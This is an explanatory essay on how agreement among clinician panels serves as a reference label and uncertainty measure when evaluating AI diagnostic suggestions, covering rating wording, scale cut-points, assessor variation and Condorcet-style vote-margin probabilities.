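# Agreement among clinicians as a measure of uncertainty when judging AI diagnostic suggestions

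## Why clinicians' votes stand in for the truth

An AI system for diagnosis takes in information about a patient, such as a written history, test results or a photograph of a rash, and returns one or more diagnostic suggestions, which are conditions that could explain it. According to the National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), clinicians also typically consider several explanations for a patient's symptoms, called a differential diagnosis, and refine the list as more information arrives. For a patient with chest pain, the list might begin with a heart attack, a blood clot in the lung and acid reflux, and a blood test or scan would then rule some of these out.

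Judging an AI's diagnostic suggestions requires an answer to compare them with. This is the reference label, which AI researchers usually call the ground truth. Medicine has a related term, reference standard, which *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (2021) defines as "the best available method" for establishing whether a condition is present. Sometimes that method is very good, as when a laboratory grows the bacterium responsible for an infection. Often it is the opinion of several clinicians, and the majority opinion becomes the reference label. The size of the majority then seems like a natural guide to how far to trust the label. For example, a label chosen by all five clinicians on a panel seems safer than one chosen by only three of them.

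### Why there is often no decisive test

Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) note in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* that most conditions lack a single error-free test. They found 81 diagnostic studies in which a panel of experts decided what was wrong with each patient. Thirty of these concerned psychiatric disorders (half of them dementia), 17 cardiovascular disease and 10 respiratory disease. Of the 63 studies that reported panel size, 29 used panels of two and 18 used panels of three.

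Fainting is a good example, because the episode is usually over by the time a patient reaches the emergency department, and no independent standard exists for what caused it. *Diagnostic accuracy of evaluation of suspected syncope in the emergency department* therefore followed patients for a year and accepted a diagnosis when the treating physician, the research physician and the follow-up all pointed to it. A cardiologist, a neurologist and an internist reviewed the remaining cases and met to discuss those they disagreed on, so some diagnoses still depended on a committee even after a year of further information.

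A second problem in evaluations of AI is that the person labelling a case cannot order a decisive test, even if one exists. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, describe doctors whom researchers hire to label cases. In a clinic these doctors would question the patient or run more tests, but as labellers they must form a working hypothesis from a single image or a short report.

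There are good reasons to use a panel in these circumstances. Its members can read each result in the light of all the others, as a doctor would, and Bertens and colleagues cite earlier work in which several clinicians interpreted tests more accurately than one. They also accept that the process is subjective and that experts can be wrong, in which case the study will misstate the accuracy of whatever it is testing. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* says that researchers whose comparison method falls short of a reference standard should claim only agreement with that method, not accuracy. But what counts as a reference standard depends on professional opinion and practice, so an evaluator cannot use this rule to determine whether a particular panel is good enough.

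### Two uses of a panel

An evaluator can have a panel of clinicians diagnose a case and then compare the AI's answer with theirs. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), three dermatologists looked at photographs that people had taken of their own skin, and each gave up to three diagnoses. The design leaves out one dermatologist at a time so that the AI models and an individual dermatologist are tested in the same way. Before making a diagnosis, the dermatologists also had to judge whether the images were good enough to grade, and all three considered them good enough in only 318 of 716 publicly available cases.

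Alternatively, the panel can rate the AI's suggestions directly. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), two dermatology residents read 40 patient records and lists of diagnoses from a language model, without knowing which version of the system had produced each list. They marked each of the top five diagnoses yes, maybe or no, according to whether it was clinically appropriate to include given the information in the case. An attending dermatologist settled their disagreements. These ratings are relevance judgements, so a yes means that a diagnosis deserves consideration, which is a weaker claim than that it is correct. The residents could approve a plausible diagnosis even if it appeared nowhere in the patient's record.

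The choice between these methods can change an AI's score even if its output stays the same. Suppose the AI suggests a rare disease that none of the clinicians thought of. The suggestion counts as an error if the panel made its own diagnoses, but a panel that rates the AI's suggestions may find it sensible. However, Bertens and colleagues warn of incorporation bias, which arises when panel members see the result of the test under study and give it too much weight, so that the test looks more accurate than it is. They were concerned with panels that make a final diagnosis, but the problem seems to carry over, because clinicians who rate an AI's suggestions necessarily see them.

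Some studies combine the methods. In the questionnaire for *SymptomAI* (2026), a study of a conversational agent for assessing symptoms, clinicians list five candidate diagnoses of their own and estimate how likely a given list is to contain the correct diagnosis. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), a panel read each patient's later test results, scans and specialist notes to settle on the most reasonable final diagnosis. Two physicians then graded the AI's list against that diagnosis on a five-point scale. The top grade meant that the list contained the actual diagnosis and the next that it contained something very close, so the grading still depended on the physicians' judgment of what counted as close.

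That study also had three clinicians rate the quality of the AI's differential diagnoses, and reported the median, or middle, rating. The median is a sensible summary, but it doesn't show how much the raters differed. For example, ratings of 4, 4 and 4 have the same median as ratings of 1, 4 and 5.

### The basic terms, in one example

Suppose a man sends in a photograph of a round, red, itchy patch on his forearm. An AI suggests three diagnoses, and five dermatologists separately vote on whether each deserves consideration.

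| Suggestion | Yes votes | No votes | Vote split | Reference label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ringworm (a fungal infection) | 5 | 0 | 5-0 | Relevant |
| Coin-shaped eczema | 4 | 1 | 4-1 | Relevant |
| Rash of early Lyme disease | 3 | 2 | 3-2 | Relevant |

The five dermatologists are the panel. The vote split is how their votes divide on one item, and the reference label is the majority's choice. All three suggestions get the same label, so an evaluator who keeps only the labels cannot tell the unanimous item from the one that a single changed vote would have reversed. Inter-annotator agreement is how often the raters give the same answer across the whole set of items.

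Reliability is the extent to which repeated or parallel judgements give the same result. If five other dermatologists looked at the photograph and voted in much the same way, the votes would be reliable. Validity is the extent to which judgements match the truth. Suppose the evaluator had asked for the diagnosis and all five had answered ringworm. If a laboratory then found no fungus, and the patch cleared for good with a steroid cream, as eczema might, their answers would be consistent but wrong.

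However, the laboratory result would not show that the relevance judgement was wrong. Ringworm may have been worth considering given what the photograph showed, even though the man did not have it. Follow-up can establish what disease a patient had more easily than what a sensible doctor should have considered beforehand, so relevance judgements depend more on clinicians' opinions than diagnoses do.

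Expert ratings can be highly reliable. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five experts scored the output of AI models and of doctors, and their scores for Western diagnoses had a reliability of 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That figure is for the average of the five ratings, and a single expert's would be lower. The experts were also more consistent when rating the AI models' diagnoses (0.957) than the doctors' (0.824). Agreement therefore depends partly on what is being rated, so a panel's reliability on one set of answers cannot be assumed to hold for another.

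### Clinicians disagreed long before AI

Pathology is a hard test of the idea that experts can supply the truth, because other doctors treat the pathologist's reading of a biopsy as final. The Breast Pathology Study, or B-Path, examined how consistent those readings are. Between 2011 and 2014, 115 practising pathologists in eight US states each read 60 breast biopsies from a pool of 240, with one slide per case. The reference diagnoses came from three internationally recognised specialists, who read every slide separately and then discussed the cases they disagreed on.

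The pathologists matched the reference in 75.3% of 6,900 readings, but the rate varied greatly with the diagnosis. It was 96% for invasive cancer, 87% for benign tissue without abnormal cells, 84% for ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts) and 48% for atypia (cells that look abnormal but do not amount to cancer). Pathologists gave a less serious diagnosis than the reference in 35% of atypia readings and a more serious one in 17%.

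The study's one-in-four disagreement rate doesn't apply to breast biopsies in general, because the researchers deliberately included many difficult cases. Atypia made up 30% of the set, compared with perhaps 4% to 10% of biopsies in practice. Researchers later reweighted the results to match the mix of diagnoses among American women in their fifties, and estimated that the expert panel would confirm 92.3% of readings. Even then, the panel would confirm fewer than four in ten diagnoses of atypia. Overall agreement therefore depends a good deal on which cases a study includes.

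The pathologists had some sense of which cases were difficult. They matched the reference in 81% of the readings they considered easier and 62% of those they considered harder. This gives some hope that we can learn about a case from how clinicians respond to it. But pathologists who saw fewer than five breast cases a week matched the reference less often (72%) than those who saw 20 or more (80%), which suggests that some of the disagreement came from the readers rather than the cases.

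The three specialists also disagreed with each other. Their separate readings were unanimous in 180 of the 240 cases, or 75%. In one case, two of the three at first missed a small focus of invasive cancer, which the panel confirmed when it met. A majority vote of their first readings would have given that case a label the panel later rejected. The researchers also had no evidence that the specialists' classifications predicted patients' outcomes better than the 115 pathologists' classifications did. The 75.3% figure is a rate of agreement with the panel, and how closely it reflects accuracy is unknown.

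Psychiatric diagnoses can't be checked against a tissue slide. Before the fifth edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-5), the American handbook of psychiatric diagnosis, was published, researchers tested its categories at 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, without knowing of any previous diagnosis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports the results as kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For major depressive disorder in adults, the pooled kappa was 0.28, with individual sites ranging from 0.13 to 0.42. The kappa for post-traumatic stress disorder was much higher, at 0.67.

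The researchers pointed to patients with several disorders at once to explain the low figure for depression. Unfamiliar criteria were not the cause, since the criteria had not changed from the previous edition. One clinician might find that a patient met the criteria for depression, an anxiety disorder, alcohol use disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder, and record all four. Another might decide that post-traumatic stress disorder accounted for every symptom and record only that, so the two would disagree about the other three. A kappa of 0.28 cannot show whether they heard the same account from the patient and differed only over how to divide it up, or whether they heard different accounts, which is possible because a second interview often brings out new information.

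Psychiatrists nonetheless had good reason to care about the number. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, the editorial that accompanied the results, presents reliability as the first test of validity, because if two clinicians cannot agree on who has a disorder, researchers studying people with that diagnosis will struggle to find a common cause or response to treatment. But a reliable diagnosis is not necessarily valid. The field-trial researchers gave the example of fever, which clinicians can assess reliably even though patients who have it may have different diseases.

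### The argument from agreement to uncertainty

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) observes that evaluations of AI typically assume each question has one correct or preferred answer, even when that answer is only the majority label and an expert might score poorly against it. Keeping the full split of votes seems an obvious improvement, because it requires no further data and appears to show which labels are uncertain.

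Stutz and colleagues use "ground-truth uncertainty" to mean doubt about whether the reference label is right, and they divide it into two parts. Annotation uncertainty comes from problems in the labelling process, such as inexperienced raters, mistakes or a clumsy labelling tool, and better raters, or more of them, can reduce it. Inherent uncertainty arises when the available information does not determine the answer, so having more raters look at the same photograph will not remove it. Stutz and colleagues write that ground-truth uncertainty appears in practice as disagreement among raters, though it is hard to tell which kind of uncertainty caused a given disagreement.

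Evaluators who infer from a divided panel that a label is uncertain rely on several assumptions, which they rarely state. The full argument is as follows.

1. **The raters answer the same question.** In *MERLIN-DDx* (2026), three clinicians reviewed hospital admissions, but one marked only the most likely diagnosis while the others marked every documented diagnosis that fitted. Given a record of both ulcerative colitis and a viral colitis, the first reviewer marked both and the third marked the principal one. They differed without necessarily disagreeing about the patient, and the researchers sensibly calculated agreement only between the two who had followed the same protocol.

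2. **They judge independently.** Five votes carry the weight of five opinions only if the raters did not copy, persuade or otherwise lead one another. Stutz and colleagues build a form of this assumption into their own statistical model and acknowledge that it is a simplification.

3. **They are competent.** Their votes must have some tendency to follow the truth. Bertens and colleagues found that studies often called panel members experts while giving little or no information to support the description.

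4. **Their disagreement reflects doubt about the case.** It must not arise mainly from carelessness, from different habits of classification or from different thresholds for saying yes. The two psychiatrists who divide the same symptoms differently would break this premise.

5. **So the vote split measures ground-truth uncertainty.** A 5-0 vote marks a label that evaluators can trust, a 4-1 vote one that is somewhat less secure, and a 3-2 vote one that is close to open.

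## What a clinician is asked when judging relevance

Using agreement to measure uncertainty assumes that every clinician on a panel answers the same question. Showing them all the same screen with the same wording doesn't ensure this, because words like "relevant" and "appropriate" leave clinicians to decide for themselves what standard a suggestion must meet. If they apply different standards, their votes will split even when they agree about the patient.

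### Five questions about one suggestion

Suppose a 60-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a fever, a cough that brings up phlegm, and chest pain when she breathes in. Her X-ray shows a shadow in one lung. An AI system ranks pneumonia first among the possible diagnoses and pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, fourth. Her doctors treat her for pneumonia, and a scan finds no clot. Whether a clinician judges the fourth suggestion to be good depends on what the clinician is asked about it.

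| Question | Verdict on pulmonary embolism | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | No | The scan found no clot |
| Is it plausible? | Yes | A clot can cause chest pain on breathing, and sometimes a fever and a shadow on the X-ray |
| Is it relevant? | Yes, narrowly | It is unlikely, but missing it could kill her |
| Is it useful? | Not very | An emergency doctor would have thought of it anyway |
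| Is it safe to act on? | It depends on the action | A blood test carries little risk, but a blood thinner given without a scan could cause bleeding |

Plausibility depends only on how well the condition fits the findings, while relevance also depends on the consequences of overlooking it. Usefulness depends on who is reading, because a suggestion that gives a specialist no new information may help a trainee.

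Suppose five clinicians vote on whether pulmonary embolism is relevant, and all five put the chance of a clot at 3%. Three vote yes because they take "relevant" to mean worth ruling out, and two vote no because they take it to mean likely enough for a short list. The vote splits 3-2 even though all five hold the same view of the patient. Conversely, few clinicians would deny that a clot "could be considered" in someone with chest pain, so a question worded that loosely would produce a 5-0 vote from which the evaluator would learn very little.

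Researchers have not settled on what "relevance" and "usefulness" mean. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, reviewed 71 studies in which people rated the output of medical language models. Many of the studies concerned answering questions or educating patients rather than diagnosis. Their relevance category included 17 studies in which raters judged whether an answer addressed the question, 8 in which they judged whether it suited the patient's circumstances, and 20 in which they judged whether it gave guidance someone could act on. They classified "usefulness" as relevance, completeness or clarity, depending on how each study defined it. Five studies did not define their criteria. Forty-seven studies had five or fewer raters, so one clinician's interpretation of a term could noticeably change a result.

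### How the question changes agreement

Cingar Alpay, Avci and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT-4o in delirium recognition*, asked a geriatrician and a neurologist three questions about the same AI output. They took 20 published case reports of older patients with delirium, a sudden state of confusion, removed every mention of the word "delirium", and asked two language models for three possible diagnoses and a single most likely one. The two clinicians separately rated the output on five-point scales.

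The clinicians' agreement depended heavily on the question they were asked. The researchers measured it with the intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement. It was 0.863 for whether a diagnosis matched the reference (concordance), 0.419 for whether the output could help a clinician reach the right conclusion (decision-support value), and 0.228 for whether a diagnosis was reasonable given the case (clinical plausibility).

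This is probably because the clinicians had a known answer to compare with when they judged concordance, but not when they judged plausibility. Their ratings also show that they treated these as separate questions. When a model missed delirium, the median rating was 1.5 for concordance but 3.25 for plausibility, which is above the middle of the scale. For one patient, ChatGPT-4o suggested sepsis-associated encephalopathy, hepatic encephalopathy and encephalitis. The researchers counted this as a miss because they accepted only the word "delirium", though encephalopathy, a general disturbance of brain function, can look much the same.

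The intraclass correlations of 0.863 for concordance and 0.228 for plausibility probably exaggerate how much more the raters agreed on concordance. The coefficient compares the raters' differences with the spread of ratings across items, so the same amount of disagreement gives a lower coefficient when the ratings are less spread out. The plausibility ratings were much less spread out, with medians of 3.25 for missed cases and 4.5 for identified ones, compared with 1.5 and 5 for concordance. The exact figures also deserve little weight because there were only 20 cases and two raters, who came from different specialties.

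Clinicians sometimes agree more on other questions than on correctness. Martini, Schluessel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of the Perceived Accuracy, Relevance, and Safety*, asked ten geriatricians to rate 50 ChatGPT answers to questions that older patients often ask. The raters had no reference answer. "Accuracy" meant that a statement seemed correct and clinically plausible to the rater, which combines two of the questions in the table above. "Relevance" meant usefulness for educating patients, and "harm" meant the likelihood of injury if someone followed the advice. On five-point scales, the median ratings were 4.32 for accuracy, 4.51 for relevance and 1.59 for harm.

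The geriatricians agreed less on how to rank the answers. The researchers measured this with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all raters put the items in the same order and close to 0 when their orders have nothing in common. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.62. In three of the four topics the researchers could analyse, the geriatricians ranked the answers more consistently by harm than by accuracy. For the treatment of urinary incontinence, for example, W was 0.623 for harm and 0.287 for accuracy. But each figure comes from only three or four answers, and only 12 of the 75 possible combinations of disease, topic and question had that many. It is safer to conclude that raters can agree that a set of answers is good, by giving nearly all of them a 4 or a 5, without agreeing on which is best.

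The format of a question matters as well as its wording. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians rate 300 answers to patients' questions, some written by doctors and some by language models. Three physicians rated each answer. The physicians judged each answer as a whole and up to six of its sentences one at a time. The table gives their agreement as Randolph's kappa, a coefficient that corrects for chance. Each sentence-level cell has two values because the researchers combined the grades in two ways.

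| Question | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 0.74 | 0.90, 0.88 |
| Is it relevant to what the patient asked? | 0.71 | 0.32, 0.29 |
| Does it communicate risks? | 0.24 | 0.43, 0.27 |

Splitting the answers into sentences raised agreement about correctness but more than halved agreement about relevance. Bologna and colleagues suggest that a physician can check a factual claim on its own, whereas the relevance of a sentence depends on the text around it. Agreement about risks was poor in both formats, perhaps because judging risks required physicians to notice what an answer had left out. The physicians' confidence did not reflect these differences, averaging 3.37 out of 5 for whole answers and 3.40 for sentences.

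An evaluator of diagnostic suggestions must similarly choose whether to show clinicians one suggestion at a time or the whole list. Pulmonary embolism may seem alarmist when shown alone but sensible when listed fourth, after three more likely conditions. Clinicians may therefore vote differently depending on the format, although the effect could be larger or smaller than it is for patients' questions.

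*MERLIN-DDx* recorded its reviewers' instructions, so the researchers knew that the third reviewer, who marked only the most likely diagnosis, had answered a different question from the other two. The third reviewer's selections were identical to the first reviewer's in 82 of 121 cases (68%), while the two reviewers who shared a protocol matched exactly in 89% of the 236 cases they both read. Someone who saw only the selections would have concluded that the third reviewer disagreed with the other two.

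Some of that apparent disagreement came from the instructions. In a further 15 cases, the third reviewer chose some of the first reviewer's diagnoses and left out the others, as the narrower protocol required. Counting these cases as compatible raises the figure to 97 of 121, or 80%, so the instructions account for a little over half of the gap between 68% and 89%. The rest of the gap may reflect real disagreement or differences in the cases, since the third reviewer read admissions for breathlessness and headache that the second did not. An evaluator needs a record of the instructions to start separating these explanations.

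### Scales and cut-points

A yes/no question is quick to answer and gives a simple vote split. But clinicians rarely think of a diagnosis as simply relevant or not, so each has to choose a cut-point at which "possibly" becomes "yes", and the evaluator never sees where it is. A graded scale records more of each clinician's opinion and lets the evaluator choose the cut-point afterwards.

That choice can determine the result. Suppose five clinicians grade the suggestion of pulmonary embolism from 1 to 4, where 1 means it should not be on the list, 2 that it could be, 3 that it should be and 4 that it must be. Their grades are 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2. Only two of the ten possible pairs of clinicians gave the same grade, so raw agreement is 20%. The evaluator then merges the grades into yes and no.

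| Grades that count as yes | Vote split | Reference label | Raw agreement between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 5-0 | Relevant | 100% |
| 3 and 4 | 3-2 | Relevant | 40% |
| 4 only | 1-4 | Not relevant | 60% |

The same five clinicians' grades can produce a unanimous yes, a bare majority for yes or a clear majority for no, depending on where the evaluator sets the cut-point between yes and no. If the evaluator reports only the split, readers can't tell which cut-point was used. An evaluator who sets it after seeing the grades can choose the level of agreement.

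Merging grades never lowers raw agreement, because two clinicians who gave the same grade still match afterwards. Merging usually raises agreement, since some pairs who gave different grades now match. Part of that increase is due to chance. Two people who choose at random among four equally likely grades agree 25% of the time, and with two grades they agree 50% of the time. A coefficient that corrects for chance can therefore rise or fall when grades are merged.

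In a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, twelve practising clinicians in the United States, who did not know which system had written each answer, scored AI answers to 100 questions that physicians had asked a language model during their work. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* counts 1,800 annotations, which is consistent with three clinicians scoring each answer from six systems. The emergency physician John Lee (2026), in *Medicine Doesn't Have a Ground Truth*, reports that the clinicians used a four-point scale on four dimensions. Krippendorff's alpha, another coefficient that corrects for chance, was only 0.10 to 0.20, where 0 is the level expected from chance.

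Lee adds that agreement became respectable once the researchers merged the four grades into acceptable and unacceptable. He gives no figure and does not say whether the measure of agreement corrects for chance. If it does, the clinicians probably shared a sense of what was acceptable and differed over finer degrees of quality. If he means raw agreement, some of the improvement was bound to happen because there were fewer grades to choose from.

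Merging grades can still be the right decision. Bologna and colleagues reduced five grades to three because the distinction between "agree" and "partially agree" added variation but no useful information. With diagnostic suggestions, though, the difference between "could be on the list" and "should be on the list" may be what the evaluator wants to know. It seems better to describe each grade in words, give an example and fix the cut-point before anyone votes. Yang and colleagues found studies whose raters had interpreted the same criteria differently or struggled to tell neighbouring grades apart, and they recommend practice ratings beforehand.

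### What search-engine evaluators learned by swapping assessors

The company behind UpToDate Expert AI, one of the tools that did poorly in the *Nature Medicine* study, objected that the study lacked a "rigorous clinical reference standard", according to Spichak (2026). The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but an alpha of 0.10 to 0.20 lends the complaint some support. The ranking of the systems can still be reliable even if the ratings of individual answers are not. Researchers who evaluate search engines studied this problem long before the *Nature Medicine* study.

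Researchers compare search engines using a fixed set of topics and documents, and an assessor decides which documents are relevant to each topic. Demeester and Develder (2015) point out that assessors often judge relevance for users they have never met. A clinician who labels cases for an AI evaluation is in much the same position, judging on behalf of the treating doctor.

Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested whether using different assessors would change the ranking of search systems. She had three sets of relevance judgements for each of 48 topics. She built 100,000 alternative answer keys by picking one set at random for each topic, then ranked the systems under each key. The assessors often disagreed about individual documents, but the rankings barely changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and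 -1 for reversed ones, was roughly 0.89 to 0.95 between rankings from different assessors.

Evaluators of systems that answer factual questions found something similar at TREC, a series of evaluations organised by the US standards agency NIST. TREC's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* gives a mean tau of 0.963 between rankings based on different single judges, which means about 2% of pairs of systems changed places. The mean tau between single-judge rankings and the ranking from adjudicated judgements was 0.956, so adjudication made little difference to how the systems ranked.

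Disagreements that don't depend on which system is being judged tend to affect all the systems alike. Suppose clinicians mislabel one suggestion in ten at random. If 80% of one AI's suggestions are truly relevant, it will score 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. An AI whose true figure is 70% will score 66%. Both scores are too low and the gap has shrunk from ten points to eight, but the better system still scores higher on average. Such scores may be good enough for choosing which of two systems to buy, but they would mislead a hospital that needs to know how many suggestions its doctors can expect to be relevant.

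There is some evidence that the lesson carries over to medicine. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Jena, 2026), 149 physicians chose between AI answers to questions from their own specialties. AI judges differed systematically from the physicians but generally agreed with them on the best system.

That result concerns a change of judge within one study, but rankings can reverse between studies. Jena's physicians preferred OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool, to three general-purpose models. In the *Nature Medicine* study, clinicians rated three general-purpose models above OpenEvidence. The studies used different model versions and different questions, and Jena's questions came largely from queries physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence. Clinicians chose between two answers in one study and graded each answer in the other. The two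 results therefore don't show how much of the reversal came from the judges.

Medical evaluations also often lack the conditions that made the search rankings stable, including a large number of items. In the example above, with 50 suggestions from each AI, the standard error of the eight-point gap is about nine points, so the worse system could easily come out ahead. With 1,000 suggestions from each, the standard error falls to about two points.

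When systems are close together, a high correlation across the whole ranking can also hide a change at the top. Ten systems form 45 pairs, so if only the best two swap places, tau is still 0.956. Search evaluators who compare dozens of systems may reasonably ignore one swap, but a hospital choosing between the two leading products cannot. If a study compares only two systems, a swap reverses its conclusion.

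The most serious problem is error that favours one kind of system. One AI might list only the most likely conditions, while another reserves a place for a dangerous condition such as pulmonary embolism. Clinicians who take "relevant" to mean "likely" will consistently rate the second AI lower, and adding more cases will make the evaluator more confident in the result without correcting the error.

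Bologna and colleagues may have found an error of this kind. Doctors' answers ranked last for correctness when physicians judged whole answers (0.78, against 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama), but first when they judged individual sentences (0.99, against 0.98 and 0.93). The researchers suspect that the physicians had been giving the models credit for longer and more elaborate answers. If so, this shared preference could have both raised agreement and distorted the ranking.

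## What 5-0, 4-1 and 3-2 votes imply

Even if five clinicians understand a question in the same way and answer it without influencing one another, their vote split has no fixed meaning. If each is right 80% of the time, a 3-2 vote for "relevant" is 80% likely to be right when half of the AI's suggestions are relevant, but only 31% likely when a tenth are. To see why, we can start with a panel whose votes contain no information.

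### Votes decided by coin tosses

If each of five raters ignores the case and tosses a fair coin, there are 32 equally likely sets of votes. Two are unanimous, 10 split 4-1 and 20 split 3-2. Over many items, 6.25% are therefore unanimous, 31.25% split 4-1 and 62.5% split 3-2.

Raters who guess at random thus produce a unanimous label for one item in 16. *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes* calls the notes on which all five votes matched "gold ground truth" and reports perfect agreement on them, with a kappa of 1. This kappa is not evidence that the labels are good, because the researchers selected the notes for their matching votes, and random votes selected the same way would also score 1.

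Real panels can agree much more often than coin flips would. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* reports how five radiologists voted on 500 chest X-rays. On whether the lungs contained an opacity (an unusually white area), they were unanimous for 269 X-rays, split 4-1 on 125 and split 3-2 on 106. Five fair coin flips per X-ray would have given about 31, 156 and 313.

But raters who guess may favor one answer, which makes them agree more often. Five raters who each say yes at random to 90% of items will be unanimous 59% of the time and split 3-2 only 8% of the time. This can't explain the radiologists' agreement, since their majority found an opacity in only 53% of the X-rays. It could explain much of the agreement on an AI's suggestions if nearly all the suggestions seem acceptable.

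### A panel's votes on 100 suggestions

Five clinicians voting on a diagnostic suggestion form ten pairs, and an evaluator can count how many pairs gave the same answer. In a 5-0 vote, all ten did. In a 4-1 vote, the four who agree form six pairs. In a 3-2 vote, the majority forms three pairs and the minority one, for a total of four.

| Vote split | Suggestions | Agreeing pairs per suggestion | Agreeing pairs in total |
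|---|---|---|---|
| 5-0 | 60 | 10 of 10 | 600 |
| 4-1 | 25 | 6 of 10 | 150 |
| 3-2 | 15 | 4 of 10 | 60 |
| All | 100 | | 810 of 1,000 |

The panel's average pairwise agreement is 0.81. A panel with 68 unanimous votes, one 4-1 vote and 31 3-2 votes would have the same average, but twice as many labels that would change if one clinician switched their vote. An evaluator who reports only the average hides this difference.

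In *From risk classification to clinical action*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AI advice on preventing foot ulcers against the judgement of five experts, who separately assessed 20 patients with diabetes. The experts then met to resolve their disagreements, and all five approved a final answer for every case. The researchers also reported the votes from before the discussion, so readers can see which of the agreed answers had been contested.

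### How the vote margin sets the odds

Suppose half of all suggestions are relevant, and each of the five clinicians is right 80% of the time on both relevant and irrelevant suggestions. Suppose also that their errors are independent. This second assumption would fail if a misleading photograph led all five to make the same mistake.

Three clinicians vote yes and two vote no. If the suggestion is relevant, three were right and two were wrong, and the probability of those votes is 0.8³ × 0.2². If it is irrelevant, the probability is 0.2³ × 0.8². The first probability is four times the second, so the odds are 4 to 1 that the majority is right. These are the same odds as for a single yes vote, because each no vote cancels a yes vote.

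In general, if each clinician is right with probability *p* and the majority leads by *m* votes:

odds that the majority is right = prior odds × (*p* / (1 − *p*))^*m*

The prior odds, meaning the odds that the majority's answer is right before anyone votes, are even here. With *p* at 0.8, the odds that the majority is right are 1,024 to 1 (4⁵) after a 5-0 vote, 64 to 1 (4³) after a 4-1 vote and 4 to 1 after a 3-2 vote. The table gives the corresponding probabilities at this and other levels of accuracy.

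| Vote split | Margin | Clinicians right 60% of the time | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-0 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.986 | 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| 4-1 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.985 | 0.999 |
| 3-2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

A 3-2 vote is no stronger evidence than one clinician's opinion, however accurate the clinicians are. A unanimous vote from five clinicians who are each right 60% of the time is weaker evidence than the opinion of one who is right 90% of the time. Evaluators therefore can't tell from the split alone how far to trust a label, and they rarely know their raters' accuracy.

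The formula goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, though his version left out the prior odds. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2004) added them and showed that a jury of 1,000 that votes 507 to 493 gives stronger evidence than a unanimous jury of 12, because its margin is 14 rather than 12. Likewise, a 4-1 vote on a clinical panel gives exactly as much evidence as a 3-0 vote.

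### When few suggestions are relevant

An AI that lists many unlikely diagnoses will produce mostly irrelevant suggestions. Suppose only 100 of its 1,000 suggestions are relevant, and the five clinicians are still right 80% of the time. About 20 of the relevant suggestions will get a 3-2 vote for "relevant". About 46 of the 900 irrelevant ones will too, because there are so many more of them. Only 31% of the suggestions with this vote are actually relevant.

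| Vote split | Half are relevant | 10% are relevant, majority votes "relevant" | 10% are relevant, majority votes "not relevant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-0 | 0.999 | 0.99 | over 0.999 |
| 4-1 | 0.985 | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| 3-2 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.97 |

An evaluator who wanted the most probable label would overrule the majority on every 3-2 vote for "relevant". A 3-2 vote against relevance is more trustworthy than it looks. Rarer conditions require larger panels. List calculates that if the prior probability is 1% and raters are right 75% of the time, 99% confidence requires a margin of nine votes, which is impossible with a panel of five.

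Clinicians may also be better at recognising relevant suggestions than irrelevant ones. Suppose they count any suggestion worth a moment's thought as relevant, and so say yes to 95% of relevant suggestions and 40% of irrelevant ones. They are still right more than half the time on both kinds. Each yes now multiplies the odds that a suggestion is relevant by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, while each no divides them by 0.60/0.05, or 12.

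If half of the suggestions are relevant, a 5-0 vote for relevance is right with probability 0.99, a 4-1 vote with probability 0.73 and a 3-2 vote with probability 0.09. The 3-2 majority is probably wrong because two refusals from such lenient raters outweigh three approvals. A 3-0 vote is much more likely to be right (0.93) than a 4-1 vote, although both have a margin of three. List proves that, in general, the margin alone no longer determines how likely the majority is to be right once raters are more accurate on one answer than the other.

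### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet is better known for his 1785 theorem about majorities in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem assumes that voters are right or wrong independently of one another and that all have the same probability, above one half, of being right. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as an odd-numbered group grows, and the probability approaches 1. The votes behave like tosses of a coin biased towards the right answer, which becomes more likely to come up most often as the number of tosses increases.

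Gottlieb and Hussain (2015), in *Voting for Image Scoring and Assessment (VISA)*, apply the theorem to doctors who score medical images in drug trials. If each reader is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time with three readers, 94.2% with five and 96.7% with seven. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* describes the theorem's counterpart, that larger groups do worse if individuals are right less than half the time. If five clinicians were each right on only 40% of cases of an unfamiliar disease, their majority would usually be wrong, and even their unanimous votes would be right only 12% of the time.

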